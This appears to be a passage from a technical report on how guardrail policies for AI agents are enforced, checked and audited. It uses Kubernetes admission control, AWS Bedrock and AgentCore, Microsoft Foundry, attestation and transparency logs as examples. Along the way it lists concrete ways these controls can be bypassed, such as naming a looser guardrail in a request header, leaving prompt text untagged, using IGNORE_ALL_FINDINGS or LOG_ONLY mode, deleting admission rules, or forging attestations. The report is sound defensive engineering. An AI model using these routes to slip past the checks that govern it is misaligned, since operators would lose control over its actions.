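A stale server is much easier to detect if every response includes the digest of the policy that the server applied. A monitor compares each digest with the approved one, so it can detect a stale server from its first response. At 100 requests a second, about two responses each second would have the wrong digest. Idle servers send no responses, so servers should also report their digest on a schedule, with an alarm for any that stop reporting.

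The monitor should rely on a digest rather than a version label. An OPA bundle can include a revision label, but the bundle's builder can set it to any text. A digest is good evidence only against accidental mismatches, because an attacker who controls a server can make it report the approved digest while applying another policy.

### Public logs

A company could show customers and regulators one approved policy and use another. Public transparency logs make this harder. The operator can add entries to such a log but cannot remove them unnoticed. Web browsers already rely on these logs to expose fraudulent website certificates.

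The log computes a digest of each entry, combines the digests in pairs, and repeats this until one digest covers the whole log. The operator can prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular policy by supplying only about 20 digests. Anyone who kept an earlier digest of the whole log can also check that the operator has not rewritten its history.

An AI company could log the digest of every policy without publishing the text. Outsiders would see when the policy changed, and an auditor with access to the text could match it to an entry. xAI published its Grok prompts, but that did not let an auditor match the prompt on its servers to the published text. A log can also contain harmful entries, so someone has to check it for anomalies. In the TanStack case, SLSA suggests that an alert for packages published during failed workflow runs could have cut the exposure by hours.

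### Hardware attestation

A log entry doesn't prove that a server has the logged policy in memory. To provide that proof, some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the operating system cannot read or change. As the program loads, the processor computes a digest of it, called a measurement. A client sends a random number, and the processor returns the measurement and the number, signed with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The random number stops the host from replaying an old answer.

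The measurement usually covers the guardrail program at start-up but not a policy the program downloads later. Each time it loads a policy, the program therefore has to compute the policy's digest and include it in the signed answer. The client can trust this digest because the measurement identifies the code that computed it.

Keeping the guardrail in a separate program from the agent helps. Kaptein and colleagues point out that nobody can audit or update a guardrail independently if it is embedded in the agent. A measurement of the combined program would also change with every edit to the agent.

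The client also needs to know that requests go through the attested program. The shop's payment system could accept refund orders only if they are signed with a key held inside that program and nowhere else. Otherwise, a server could run the genuine guardrail but send refund orders that bypass it.

Apple combines attestation with a public log in Private Cloud Compute, the service it announced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. A user's device sends data only to servers that can prove they are running software listed in the log. Apple built this to protect users' privacy, but a company could use the same method to show which guardrail it was running.

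### Who controls the host and the keys

On an ordinary server, an administrator can undo most of these protections. OPA reads its public key and the signature requirement from its configuration, so anyone who can edit the configuration can replace the key or remove the requirement. Someone who can replace the OPA program itself can remove the check. The shop would need a separate system, under someone else's control, to verify the program and its configuration before OPA starts.

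Hardware attestation protects against an administrator who has only software access, but it can fail against someone with physical access. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a cheap device on the memory connection to extract the keys with which Intel processors sign attestations. With such a key, a machine's owner could forge proof that an approved guardrail was running when none was. Renting servers from a cloud company makes the attack harder for the deployer, but not for the cloud company. An AI lab with its own data centre has physical access to the machines about which outsiders want proof.

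The job that tests a policy should not be able to read the signing key, because anyone who can change the job could then sign anything. On GitHub, a project can reach SLSA's level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing its own, which keeps the key away from the project's developers. According to SLSA, trust then moves to whoever controls the shared workflow. At the shop, that might be two or three platform engineers, none of whom should also be able to approve a change to the refund cap.

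## Admission control: checking every write to the live policy store

Kubernetes is a detailed example of admission control. There is a published list of ways to bypass its controls, and since 2026 it has offered a remedy for two of their weaknesses.

People and programs change a Kubernetes cluster's settings by sending requests to its API server, which stores accepted changes in a database called etcd. Suppose the shop keeps its refund policy there, as a custom object with a field for the cap. The policy store is then etcd, and the API server is its interface. The release job and the admin console both send their changes to the API server, so one set of rules covers both.

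### One write, from request to storage

A support manager raises the cap from $100 to $120 in the console. The Kubernetes documentation describes how the API server handles such a request.

1. Authentication. The server establishes who sent the request from a certificate, password or token. If it cannot, it returns error 401.
2. Authorization. The server checks whether this user may perform this action on this object. Approval from one authorization module is enough. If they all refuse, the server returns error 403.
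3. Mutating admission. Rules can modify the object, for example to fill in a currency that the manager left out.
4. Format validation. The server checks that the object fits its type, so the cap has to be a number.
5. Validating admission. Further rules accept or reject the object but cannot change it. A single rejection ends the request.
6. Storage. The server writes the object to etcd.

Authorization depends on the user, the action and the object, but not on the object's new contents. It can let support managers edit the cap, but it cannot stop them from setting it above $200. Admission rules can, because they receive the new version of the object and, for an edit, the old one too.

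The validating rules have to run after the mutating ones. Kubernetes does not run mutating webhooks (outside services that can edit the object) in a consistent order, so one may overwrite another's changes. A check that ran between them might approve a $120 cap that a later webhook changed. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* therefore recommends a validating rule to confirm the final state.

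Admission control applies to creating, changing and deleting objects, but not to reading them. Each rule lists the operations it covers, and many examples in the documentation list only creation and updates. A rule like that would not run if someone deleted the refund policy. If the enforcement point treats a missing cap as no limit, the deletion would remove the limit without any check.

### Validating webhooks

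A validating webhook is a separate web service that the API server calls to decide whether to allow a write. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, the API server sends the webhook the user's name and groups, the operation, and the old and new versions of the object. The webhook returns true or false, with an optional explanation for the user. Because the operator writes the webhook, it can apply any logic and consult other systems.

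The API server waits 10 seconds for the webhook to respond by default, and the operator can set this limit to anything from 1 to 30 seconds. The shop's replay test cannot run in that time, but the webhook could check for a signed record that the policy has already passed the test.

The `failurePolicy` setting determines what happens if the webhook times out or returns an error. `Fail`, the default, rejects the write, while `Ignore` lets it through as if the webhook did not exist. Kubernetes' *Securing Admission Controllers* points out that `Fail` stops an attacker from getting past a webhook by disabling it, though an outage then blocks legitimate changes too.

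The good-practice guide recommends `Ignore` for mutating webhooks, as long as a validating rule checks the result. If the shop's currency webhook is down, a complete policy can still go through, and the validating rule rejects a policy with no currency.

A webhook can also prevent its own recovery. The guide describes one that accepts new programs only if they have a certain label, which the webhook's own program lacks. When the machine running the webhook fails, Kubernetes tries to start a copy elsewhere, and the surviving webhook rejects the copy. Exempting the webhook's namespace, a named section of the cluster, fixes this. The shop should then keep its refund policy in a different namespace, because the webhook no longer checks the exempt one.

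### Writes that do not match a rule

The API server calls a webhook only for requests that match the webhook's configuration, so a working webhook can still miss a write that it was meant to check. Kubernetes warns that if the match depends on an object's labels, users can skip the webhook by changing the labels. Even so, one example in Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* exempts any deployment with the label `exempt: true`. If the shop had a rule like that, anyone who could edit the refund policy could add the label and raise the cap in the same edit.

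Upgrades can also change which requests reach a webhook. If a webhook's rule covers only an old version of an object type, it stops matching when Kubernetes removes that version. Since v1.37, Kubernetes by default no longer calls webhooks for six types of authentication and permission queries, because a faulty webhook there could stop a cluster from using its own login system. An operator whose webhook relied on those queries might notice only that the calls had stopped.

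The shop can test for such gaps without risk. Kubernetes supports dry runs, in which a request goes through admission but the server never stores the result. A scheduled job could submit a cap of $1,000 as a dry run every few minutes and raise an alarm if the server accepts it.

### Built-in rules written as expressions

For simpler checks, Kubernetes can evaluate a rule inside the API server, without waiting for an outside service. The rule is written in the Common Expression Language (CEL). For example, `object.spec.replicas <= 5` limits a deployment to five copies of a program. The Kubernetes project recommends CEL over webhooks where possible.

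The shop could write `object.spec.cap <= 2 * oldObject.spec.cap` to catch typing errors. This rejects a jump from $100 to $1,000, but someone could still get there in four writes, through $200, $400 and $800. A new policy also has no old object to compare with, so the rule's author has to exempt creation. A user could then delete the refund policy and create a new one with a $1,000 cap. A second rule with a fixed ceiling, such as `object.spec.cap <= 500`, blocks both workarounds.

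A rule has no effect until a second object, called a binding, specifies where it applies. The binding also determines whether a violation blocks the request, warns the user or only goes into the audit log.

The ceiling can be stored in a third object, a parameter, so that the shop can use $500 in production and $10,000 in a test environment. The binding has to specify what happens if the parameter is missing. `Allow` lets the request through, while `Deny` blocks it only if the rule's `failurePolicy` is set to `Fail`. An operator who combines `Deny` with a `failurePolicy` of `Ignore` might believe the check is strict, even though deleting the parameter would turn it off.

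Misspelled field names have a similar effect. Kubernetes checks for them in new rules, but not in rules about custom object types like the shop's refund policy. A rule that refers to `object.spec.capp` produces an error on every write. With `Fail`, nobody can change the cap, so someone soon investigates, but with `Ignore`, every change goes through and people may assume for years that the rule works.

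CEL works well for caps and lists of permitted tools because a short formula can check them. It can confirm that a system prompt contains a required sentence, but it can't predict how a model will behave when it receives the prompt. For prompts, the shop would still need the webhook that checks for a signed test result.

### Routes around the API server

All these rules run inside the API server or when the API server calls them, so they do not apply to changes that bypass it. The Kubernetes project maintains a list of ways to bypass the API server. Kubernetes runs programs in containers, groups containers into pods, and places pods on machines called nodes. A program called the kubelet starts and manages the pods on each node.

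| Route | Exposure | Main remedies | Equivalent at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static pods | The kubelet loads pods directly from a local directory or web address | Turn the feature off where a node does not need it; restrict and audit access to the files | A local settings file that overrides the store |
| Kubelet API | Direct requests can run commands in the node's containers | Require authentication; restrict the network port; grant narrow permissions | A maintenance port on the enforcement point |
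| etcd | A client can change any stored object | Protect the certificates and keys; restrict the network port | A manual edit to the database |
| Container runtime socket | A user can start or control containers on the node | Limit access to the root user; keep containers from mounting the socket | Administrator access to a server that runs the enforcement point |

A static pod can run without appearing in the API server's records. The kubelet normally registers each static pod with the API server so that administrators can see it. If the pod fails admission control, the kubelet does not register it, but the pod still runs on the node. The shop would have the same problem if an enforcement point read a $1,000 cap from a local file and then reported it to the store. If the store rejected the report, the admin console would go on showing $100 while the server paid refunds of $900.

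Requests sent directly to the kubelet or to etcd also leave no entry in Kubernetes' audit log, so an investigator could not use that log to explain a cap changed this way.

Only the API server and backup tools need access to etcd, but there is no widely accepted way to give different clients different permissions. Even a certificate meant for health checks can typically read and write everything. Many ordinary databases make it easier to separate permissions. If the shop kept its policy in one of those, it could give write access only to the interface's account and read-only access to the backup tool. It could also make the $500 ceiling a database constraint, which would cover manual edits by anyone without the right to remove it.

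### The bootstrap gap and the self-protection gap

Webhook configurations and CEL rules are themselves objects that people create through the API server. The API server's developers described two problems this causes when they introduced a remedy in Kubernetes v1.36.

The bootstrap gap is the period when the API server is accepting requests but the admission rules are not yet active. It occurs when an operator sets up a new cluster, and it can be significant after a restore from backup or an etcd failure. Complete mediation would require checks during this period too. If a shop rebuilt its policy store after a failure and loaded the refund policy before the admission rules, the store would accept whatever refund cap was in the file.

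The self-protection gap exists because Kubernetes does not apply these rules to changes in the admission configuration. Without this exemption, a faulty rule could block the API changes needed to fix it. But the exemption also lets a user with enough privileges delete any rule, and no other rule created through the API can stop the deletion.

At the shop, an administrator could delete the $500 ceiling, raise the cap to $1,000 and put the ceiling back. Admission control checks only requests, so restoring the ceiling would not change the cap already in the store. An auditor who looked at the rules the next day would find them all in place.

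The usual advice is to let only cluster administrators edit the rules. This reduces how many people can delete a rule but does not limit what those people can do. Kubernetes' *KEP-5793*, the design document for the remedy, also considers tools that keep the rules in a repository and recreate any that someone deletes. It rejects them as a full solution because users can still delete a rule through the API, leaving it missing until the tool restores it. At the shop, someone could raise the cap during that interval.

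### Rules loaded from disk

The remedy is manifest-based admission control, in which the API server loads rules from files on its own disk. The idea began with a 2020 proposal for webhooks, and the 2026 design extended it to CEL rules. The feature was experimental (alpha) in v1.36 and moved to beta in v1.37 in August 2026 (Sharma, Tineo and colleagues, *Kubernetes v1.37*). The design document requires it to be on by default for beta, but it does nothing until an operator specifies a directory and puts rules in it.

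The API server loads the files before it serves any requests, which closes the bootstrap gap for those rules. If any file is invalid, the server does not start, which the developers consider safer than running without the expected rules. The rules also keep working when etcd is unavailable.

While running, the server watches the directory for changes and also checks it every minute by default. It validates new files before using them and replaces the old set of rules in one step. If a new file is invalid, the server logs the error and keeps the previous rules. This protects the running server, but the invalid file stays on disk and will stop the server from starting next time. If a configuration tool has copied the file to every API server and nobody has read the error logs, restarting all the servers could take down the whole API.

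Rules on disk can also cover the admission configuration, which closes the self-protection gap. One Kubernetes example blocks users from changing or deleting any rule with a "protected" label. It checks for the label on the old version of the rule, so a user cannot remove the label first. If the protecting rule is faulty, an operator can fix its file without going through the API.

The v1.36 announcement's version of the example lists four types of admission object, while the version in Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control* lists six. An operator who copied the shorter list would leave mutating policies and their bindings unprotected, even labeled ones. Neither version covers parameter objects, so if the shop's protected rule reads its $500 ceiling from one, someone could raise the ceiling to $10,000 without changing the rule. Rules on disk cannot use parameters because they have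 to work without data from the cluster. A ceiling in such a rule has to be written in the file itself.

Large clusters run several API servers, and each loads its own files, which Kubernetes does not synchronize. Suppose the shop has three servers, and one lacks the file with the ceiling. If each request goes to a random server, a $1,000 cap has a one in three chance of getting through. Over three attempts the chance rises to 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, so a manager who assumed the first rejection was a glitch and kept clicking "save" would probably succeed. Each server reports a digest of its rules, so a monitor can find the one that differs. The shop would also need to run its dry-run test on each server separately.

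### Who can write to the disk

According to the announcement, operators can now guarantee that a cluster administrator cannot remove their baseline rules. That is true only if the administrator cannot write to the directory or change how the API server starts. Anyone with full control of the machine can edit the files, point the server at an empty directory, or turn off an admission module with a start-up option. Some of the routes around the API server could also give access to these files, for example if a static pod on the same machine can mount them.

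The security of the files also depends on how they are delivered. The Kubernetes documentation mentions configuration tools such as Ansible and Puppet, as well as ConfigMaps, which are objects in a Kubernetes API. Anyone who can edit the ConfigMap can change the rules. If the ConfigMap is in the cluster that the rules protect, an administrator can edit it through the API, which reopens the self-protection gap.

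Rules on disk are also harder to inspect because users cannot list them through the API. The rules' names must end in `.static.k8s.io`, so people with access to the logs can tell which decisions came from them. An auditor who wants to read the rules needs the files from every API server.

The change is still worth making for the shop, mainly because it can divide authority between two groups. Support managers would set the cap in the store, and platform engineers would set the $500 ceiling on disk, through pull requests that a colleague reviews. If no platform engineer has an account that can edit the cap, setting a cap of $1,000 would require someone from each group. The ceiling should rarely change, so a slow review would do little harm. But the rules on disk would not check a write that goes directly to etcd, because they also run only in the API server.

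### Checking both the write and its use

Amazon's storage service S3 has a safeguard that also covers policies already in the store. S3 keeps files in buckets, each of which can have a policy listing who may access it. A mistake in that policy can expose private files to the internet. AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access* introduced settings to prevent this, and S3 has turned them on automatically for new buckets since April 2023.

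AWS's *PublicAccessBlockConfiguration* describes two settings for bucket policies. `BlockPublicPolicy` rejects a new policy that would allow public access, but doesn't affect policies already in place. When someone tries to use a bucket that has a public policy, `RestrictPublicBuckets` limits access to AWS's own services and authorized users in the owner's account. Two other settings do much the same for access control lists, an older way of granting permissions.

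The restriction on use covers public policies that someone wrote before the block on writing was turned on. The block on writing still helps because it gives the person making the mistake an immediate error and stops dangerous policies from accumulating. The restriction leaves the stored policy unchanged, so the bucket becomes public again if an administrator later removes the restriction.

According to AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage*, S3 treats a policy as public unless it limits access to fixed values, such as particular accounts or networks. A policy that admits a very wide range of internet addresses still counts as public. The validator therefore fails safe, because a policy that it cannot show to be private does not pass.

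The restriction can also block legitimate use. In AWS's example, a policy grants access to an AWS logging service, a second account and the public. The public grant makes the whole policy public, so S3 also blocks the second account, even though its grant was specific. The account regains access when the owner removes the public grant. An operator adding a similar restriction to live refunds would want to know first which customers it would affect.

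S3 also had a self-protection gap. A bucket's policy can let users change that bucket's block settings, so someone who can edit the policy could use it to turn off the block. AWS therefore recommends applying the block to the whole account, where a bucket's settings cannot override it. Since November 2025, companies have also been able to apply it across all their accounts (AWS, *Amazon S3 Block Public Access now supports organization-level enforcement*, 2025). New accounts inherit the block, and accounts under an organization-level policy cannot change their own account-level settings. When settings at different levels conflict, S3 applies the most restrictive combination.

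The shop can do the same with its refund cap. The policy store's interface rejects any cap above $500, and the enforcement point separately applies the lower of the stored cap and $500. If a database administrator writes $1,000 directly into the policy store, refunds still stop at $500. The enforcement point should also raise an alarm, because a higher cap would take effect as soon as someone raised or removed the $500 limit. The enforcement point must not read that limit from the same database, or the administrator could change both numbers.

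This method works for rules that software can compare. To get the more restrictive result, software can take the lower of two caps or keep only the tools that two lists both permit. System prompts can't be combined this way, and joining two of them could produce contradictory instructions, so the enforcement point can only accept or refuse a prompt as a whole.

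## Where AI platforms enforce guardrail policies

The shop could build its own enforcement point, but many deployers rent at least part of theirs from a cloud company. The check can run in the application's code, in the service that hosts the model, in a gateway that carries traffic to models and tools, or in the runtime, the program that runs the agent and makes its tool calls. Complete mediation requires every request to a model or tool to pass through the check. How close a deployer gets to complete mediation depends on where the check runs and who can change its settings.

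### In the application's code

Amazon Bedrock hosts models from many companies, and Bedrock Guardrails is its filter for harmful content, forbidden topics and personal data. An application can send text to the filter in a separate call, `ApplyGuardrail`, even if its model runs outside Bedrock. The shop's developers could screen every customer message with a few lines of code.

However, nothing outside the application requires those lines, and anyone who can release the application can remove them. If a developer adds a second chat page and forgets the call, that page gives users unfiltered access to the model. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes checks in agent or tool code as more robust than instructions in a prompt, but hard to audit once they are scattered across many tools.

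### In the model provider's service

A provider can refuse requests that lack a guardrail. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) introduced a condition that customers can add to an account's permissions so that Bedrock rejects any model call that does not use the specified guardrail. The condition applies only to the permissions that include it. Datadog's *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation* describes an automatic check for permissions that lack the condition, including broad ones that allow every action.

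Since April 2026, companies have also been able to enforce a guardrail centrally. An administrator of the company's management account selects a guardrail, and Bedrock applies it to model calls from all the accounts the administrator chooses, whether or not the application specifies one. The administrator must select a numbered version, which the other accounts cannot modify.

An enforced guardrail can still miss some model calls. Administrators must set up enforcement separately in each region. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* says they can also exclude particular models. Calls to another company's service do not pass through Bedrock at all.

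Callers can also tag the parts of a prompt that they want the guardrail to check. If Bedrock honours the tags, an application can avoid the check by leaving text untagged. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) tells administrators to prevent this by setting the option for handling tags to `ignore`, but the sample policy under that instruction sets it to `honor`, which allows the bypass.

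A mistake in a central policy affects every account the policy covers. For example, a malformed guardrail identifier makes all Bedrock calls in the target organization fail, according to AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies*. AWS therefore recommends starting with a few accounts and looking up the policy that actually applies to them after each change.

Numbered versions also matter outside central enforcement, because an application that uses one is unaffected by edits to the guardrail until someone moves the application to a new version. The sample role in AWS's *Set up permissions to use Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* can update any guardrail in the account. A sample configuration for agentgateway, a gateway for AI traffic, refers to the guardrail's working draft instead of a numbered version, so an edit to the draft would presumably reach live traffic without a release.

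Microsoft Foundry attaches a guardrail to each deployed model. Changing it requires the Foundry Account Owner role or higher, and a new assignment takes effect immediately. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn off the main filters for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm. However, a caller can override the deployment's guardrail for a single request by naming a different one in a request header. If a customer kept a loose guardrail for testing, a production application could use it by adding one line to its requests.

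The severity settings are also easy to misread. According to Microsoft's overview, the "Low" setting flags content of low severity and above, while "High" flags only the most severe content. "Low" must therefore block more, yet the same table lists it as the least restrictive setting. An employee who relied on that description to tighten a filter could loosen it instead.

Companies can set minimum guardrails for all model deployments in a Foundry subscription. Only people with certain subscription-level roles can edit these minimums, and they can exempt particular deployments. In the workflow Microsoft describes, a scan finds deployments below the minimum, and someone opens each one and fixes it. A new or edited minimum can take up to 30 minutes to appear, and the scan takes longer in large subscriptions, so a loosened guardrail could be live in the meantime.

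### At a gateway

A refund, the shop's biggest risk, is a tool call, so a filter on model calls may not check it. Bedrock AgentCore has a gateway between agents and their tools. The gateway checks each tool call against rules written in Cedar, a permissions language, and blocks any call that no rule permits. The security team can change the rules without changing the agent's code.

A Cedar rule can read the customer's membership tier from a signed login token, which the model cannot alter. The model sets the refund amount in its tool call, so the rule has to limit it. Each decision depends only on the current request and the information supplied with it, so a $100 cap would let the agent pay out $900 in nine refunds unless the shop also supplied a running total.

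AgentCore checks new rules when someone writes them. It confirms that they refer to real tools and parameters, then uses automated reasoning to look for logical errors, such as a rule that can never match anyone because it applies only to customers who are both Gold and Platinum members. When someone attaches rules to a gateway, AgentCore also looks for conflicts across the whole set.

These checks cannot detect a valid rule that differs from what its author intended. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which refunds should be "limited to $500 or less", but the rule requires an amount below 500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. A rule with an extra zero typed into the cap by mistake would also be valid.

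The person making the change can also override the findings. According to AWS's *CreatePolicy*, AgentCore rejects a policy with findings by default, but a caller can create it anyway by choosing `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`. To prevent this, the shop could give only its release job permission to create policies and ensure that the job never uses `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`.

A second setting can stop a gateway's rules from blocking any calls. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that each gateway can either enforce decisions or only log them. Because this setting is on the gateway, someone with permission to update the gateway could lift the refund cap without editing a policy. The shop's list of write paths has to include that permission.

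In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced that the same rules could use content filters. The gateway can now screen the inputs and outputs of each tool, agent or model, and a rule can, for example, block a call if the filter's confidence that the text is violent exceeds 0.7. Permissions and filter thresholds can therefore be changed through the same write path.

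All of this covers only traffic that goes through the gateway. If the refund agent has a password for the payment system, it can call that system directly, so only the gateway should hold the password.

### In the agent's runtime

A runtime can check an agent's actions without a separate gateway because it makes the tool calls itself. Foundry's runtime has four intervention points, where a guardrail can scan the user's message, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response and the final answer. If a scan finds prohibited content in a proposed call, the runtime does not make the call, and the agent stops until the user sends another message. Each point adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds of latency.

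Guardrails for agents are still in preview and apply only to agents built in Foundry's agent service. The two tool checks work only on the eight tool types Microsoft lists, which include Azure Functions and Bing search. If the shop's refund tool ran on Azure Functions and a developer moved it to an unsupported type, the runtime would stop scanning refund calls. The guardrail would still look the same in the console, and any test of the policy text would still pass. Only a test that sends a prohibited call through the live tool would show that scanning had stopped.

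Coding agents usually run on developers' computers, which makes the runtime harder to control. A company can install a settings file that only administrators may edit, but a developer with full control of the laptop could change the file or run a different agent. The settings also have to cover every way of doing the same thing, including writing to a file through the shell.

### One enforcement point for many agents

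A company that uses several of these products has to keep their policies consistent. OpenAgentFlow, the research system in which new rules took effect without changes to the agents, instead sends every agent's actions through one enforcement point. Chen and colleagues intercept each action after the agent has chosen it and before it takes effect. An adapter converts each action, such as a screen click or a tool call, into a record in a common format that shows who is acting, on what, and with what data.

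The enforcement point checks the record in up to four stages:

1. Fixed rules look for forbidden targets and high-risk operations.
2. A second check compares the data with sensitive values seen earlier in the session.
3. A semantic check assesses what the first two stages could not settle.
4. A final stage rules on unresolved cases and those that a rule has marked for review.

The session history matters when each step looks harmless on its own. An accounting agent might read payroll data, a finance agent might put it in a report, and a sales agent might email the report to a customer. The enforcement point can detect the payroll figures in the email because it recorded them when the accounting agent read them, so it does not rely on agents' statements about where data came from.

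The system made the right decision in 94% of 300 test cases that the researchers built. It blocked 164 of 172 forbidden actions and wrongly blocked 10 of 128 permitted ones. The first two stages alone reached 93.3%. An existing rule checker, AgentSpec, reached 93% when the researchers gave it the session's history, so much of the benefit may come from having that history. A policy written only in the prompt blocked nothing because the test forwarded every action the agent produced, so this result does not measure how often a prompt stops an agent from attempting a forbidden action.

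The results on an outside benchmark of 1,220 tool calls are more informative because the researchers also ran the final stage's language model alone on every case.

| | Unsafe actions missed (of 352) | Safe actions blocked (of 868) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 5 | 99 |
| OpenAgentFlow | 12 | 17 |

OpenAgentFlow was more accurate overall, at 97.6% compared with 91.5%, but it let through more than twice as many unsafe actions. A shop that pays refunds might accept that in order to block far fewer customers, but a hospital might not. In 98 runs on an Android emulator, the system blocked 82.5% of the actions it should have blocked, well below its results on prepared cases.

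Like AgentCore's gateway, OpenAgentFlow covers only the actions that pass through it.

### The options compared

The table compares the commercial options by what they cover, who can change them and how they fail.

| Enforcement point | Scope | Who may edit | Are edits validated? | If the guardrail service is down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ApplyGuardrail` call in the application | Requests for which the code makes the call | The application's developers, and anyone who may update the guardrail | Only by the developers' own tests | Depends on the developers' code |
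| Bedrock central enforcement | Bedrock calls in the chosen accounts and regions, except excluded models | Administrators of the management account | AWS raises alerts for invalid policies | Ask AWS; an invalid identifier blocks all calls |
| Foundry model guardrail | Calls to one deployment, unless a request names another guardrail | Foundry Account Owners | Microsoft must approve turning off the main filters; scans compare deployments with any central minimum | Ask Microsoft |
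| AgentCore gateway | Tool, agent and model traffic through the gateway | Anyone who may update its policies or the gateway | Yes, for logical errors, but the caller can ignore the findings | Ask AWS |
| MuleSoft gateway with Bedrock Guardrails | Model traffic through the gateway | The gateway's administrators, and anyone who may update the guardrail | Depends on how each team releases changes | Rejects requests by default; can let them through |
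| Foundry agent guardrail | Agents in Foundry's agent service, and only supported tools | Foundry Account Owners | Microsoft must approve turning off the main filters | Ask Microsoft |

MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting applications, documents most clearly what happens in an outage. By default, its gateway waits five seconds for Bedrock's filter and then returns an error to the caller. A "Fail Open" option lets traffic through unfiltered instead. The shop can test this behaviour by blocking the gateway's connection to the filter. The shop cannot switch off a filter inside AWS's or Microsoft's own service, so it has to ask the provider what would happen.

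### How central and local rules combine

Large companies usually have rules at several levels. Suppose the shop's central team caps refunds at $100, and the furniture department, whose products cost more, caps its own agent's refunds at $400.

If the most specific rule wins, the furniture agent can refund $400. This is convenient because the department knows its customers and does not have to wait for the central team. But the central cap is then only a default, so the department could just as easily set the limit at $4,000, and a test of the central policy would not detect it.

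If all the rules must hold, a refund goes through only if it is within every cap. With caps *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, the effective cap is min(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ), which here is $100. Adding a cap can never raise this minimum, so a department can tighten the limit but not loosen it. If the furniture department needs a $400 cap, the central team has to write the exception into the central rule. A department can still cause harm by setting a cap of $0, which would stop all refunds.

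*Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system proposed at Ericsson for mobile phone networks, which scores each action an AI agent proposes. By default, a score of 9 to 12 requires approval from one independent validator. A score of 13 or more requires approval from several, and they must be unanimous if the action affects emergency services. Operators can set these thresholds for the whole network, or for one type of service, agent or action. The most specific setting applies, so a small local edit can greatly change how actions are validated.

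In Sharma's example, an agent tries to save energy by switching off a cell with no traffic. The cell provides the only emergency coverage in its area. With the default weights, the action scores 1 + 3 + (1.5 × 4) + 2 + 1 + 0 = 13, the minimum for the strictest check. One validator approves because the cell is idle, but the other two object, so the system blocks the action.

If someone set that agent's own threshold to 14, the same action would need only one validator. If that validator were the one that checks traffic, the cell would be switched off. Sharma's design requires operators to authenticate before changing a policy and logs each change, but neither measure would stop an authorised person from making this one. The design has not yet been evaluated empirically, and Sharma recommends running it in logging-only mode first because small changes in weights can move actions between levels.

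If the organization, the account and the request each specify a guardrail, Bedrock Guardrails applies all three and uses the strictest setting where they overlap. In Foundry, an agent with its own guardrail uses only that one, and an agent without one inherits the model's, so a team could give an agent a looser guardrail than the model's owners chose. Foundry's subscription-wide minimums apply to model deployments, so the shop should check separately that each agent's guardrail meets them.

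In AgentCore, the result depends on whether the central team writes its rule as a permission or a prohibition. Cedar allows a request if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it. Suppose the central team permits refunds up to $100 and the furniture department adds a rule that permits refunds up to $400. A $300 refund goes through because the department's rule permits it. If the central team instead forbids refunds above $100, the gateway refuses the $300 refund no matter what rules the department adds. The central team should therefore write its limits as prohibitions, and departments should not be able to edit or delete them.

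## What the check must test

Even if every update must pass the check, the check will miss any problem it does not test for. The simplest tests examine only the policy file and should run first, because the deeper tests work only on a well-formed policy.

### Format and completeness

A format test confirms that the enforcement point can read the policy. It checks, for example, that the cap is a number and that every rule refers to a real tool. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* describes such tests for the policies that control access to customers' accounts. These tests cover grammar and good practice, and they can run before anyone attaches a policy to a user.

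Cedar, the permissions language that AgentCore's gateway uses, checks policies against a schema, which lists the application's types of user, action and data. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that this catches misspelled attributes and rules that read an optional attribute without first confirming that it is present.

Such slips can be dangerous. If a policy produces an error on a live request, Cedar ignores that policy, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). This matters most when the faulty policy is a prohibition. Suppose the shop forbids refunds with a fraud score above 80, and some requests arrive without a score. Cedar ignores the prohibition on those requests, and the refund goes through if any other rule permits it.

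A readable policy can also be incomplete. Customers are unlikely to complain about a missing prohibition, so the shop needs its own list of limits that every version must contain, such as a cap for each currency in which it pays refunds.

### CrowdStrike's 21st field

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software reads detection rules from files that the company can send out without changing the software. CrowdStrike classifies these files as configuration data, which makes them similar to guardrail policies. On 19 July 2024, one of these files passed CrowdStrike's validator but crashed the Windows computers that loaded it.

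CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs for a new type of rule. A definitions file listed 21, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. The validator relied on the definitions file, so it approved a rule that used the 21st input. When the software looked for that input, it read past the end of the list and the computer crashed.

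CrowdStrike had not caught the mismatch in several rounds of testing. Its automated tests used 12 cases, and every rule in them had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the software never had to look the value up. The first few rules of this type that CrowdStrike sent to customers had the same wildcard and caused no trouble. The July file was the first to require a particular value there.

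CrowdStrike's build tools now compare the two counts, and the software checks the length of the list before reading from it. Tests put a specific value in each field. The company now tests every new rule, not just the first of each type, and releases rules in stages.

The shop could make the same mistake if its validator were a separate program with its own code for interpreting policies. A safer check loads the proposed policy into a copy of the enforcement point used in production, then sends requests through that copy. If some servers still run an older version of the enforcement point, the check has to use that version too.

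### Comparing what two policies allow

A well-formed policy that the servers read correctly can still allow too much. Most updates are small edits to a policy people have already accepted, so a useful test is whether the new version permits anything the old one denied.

Let *r* be a request, including who is asking, which tool they want to use and with what values. The new policy grants extra access if there is at least one *r* for which

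allow_new(*r*) ∧ ¬allow_old(*r*)

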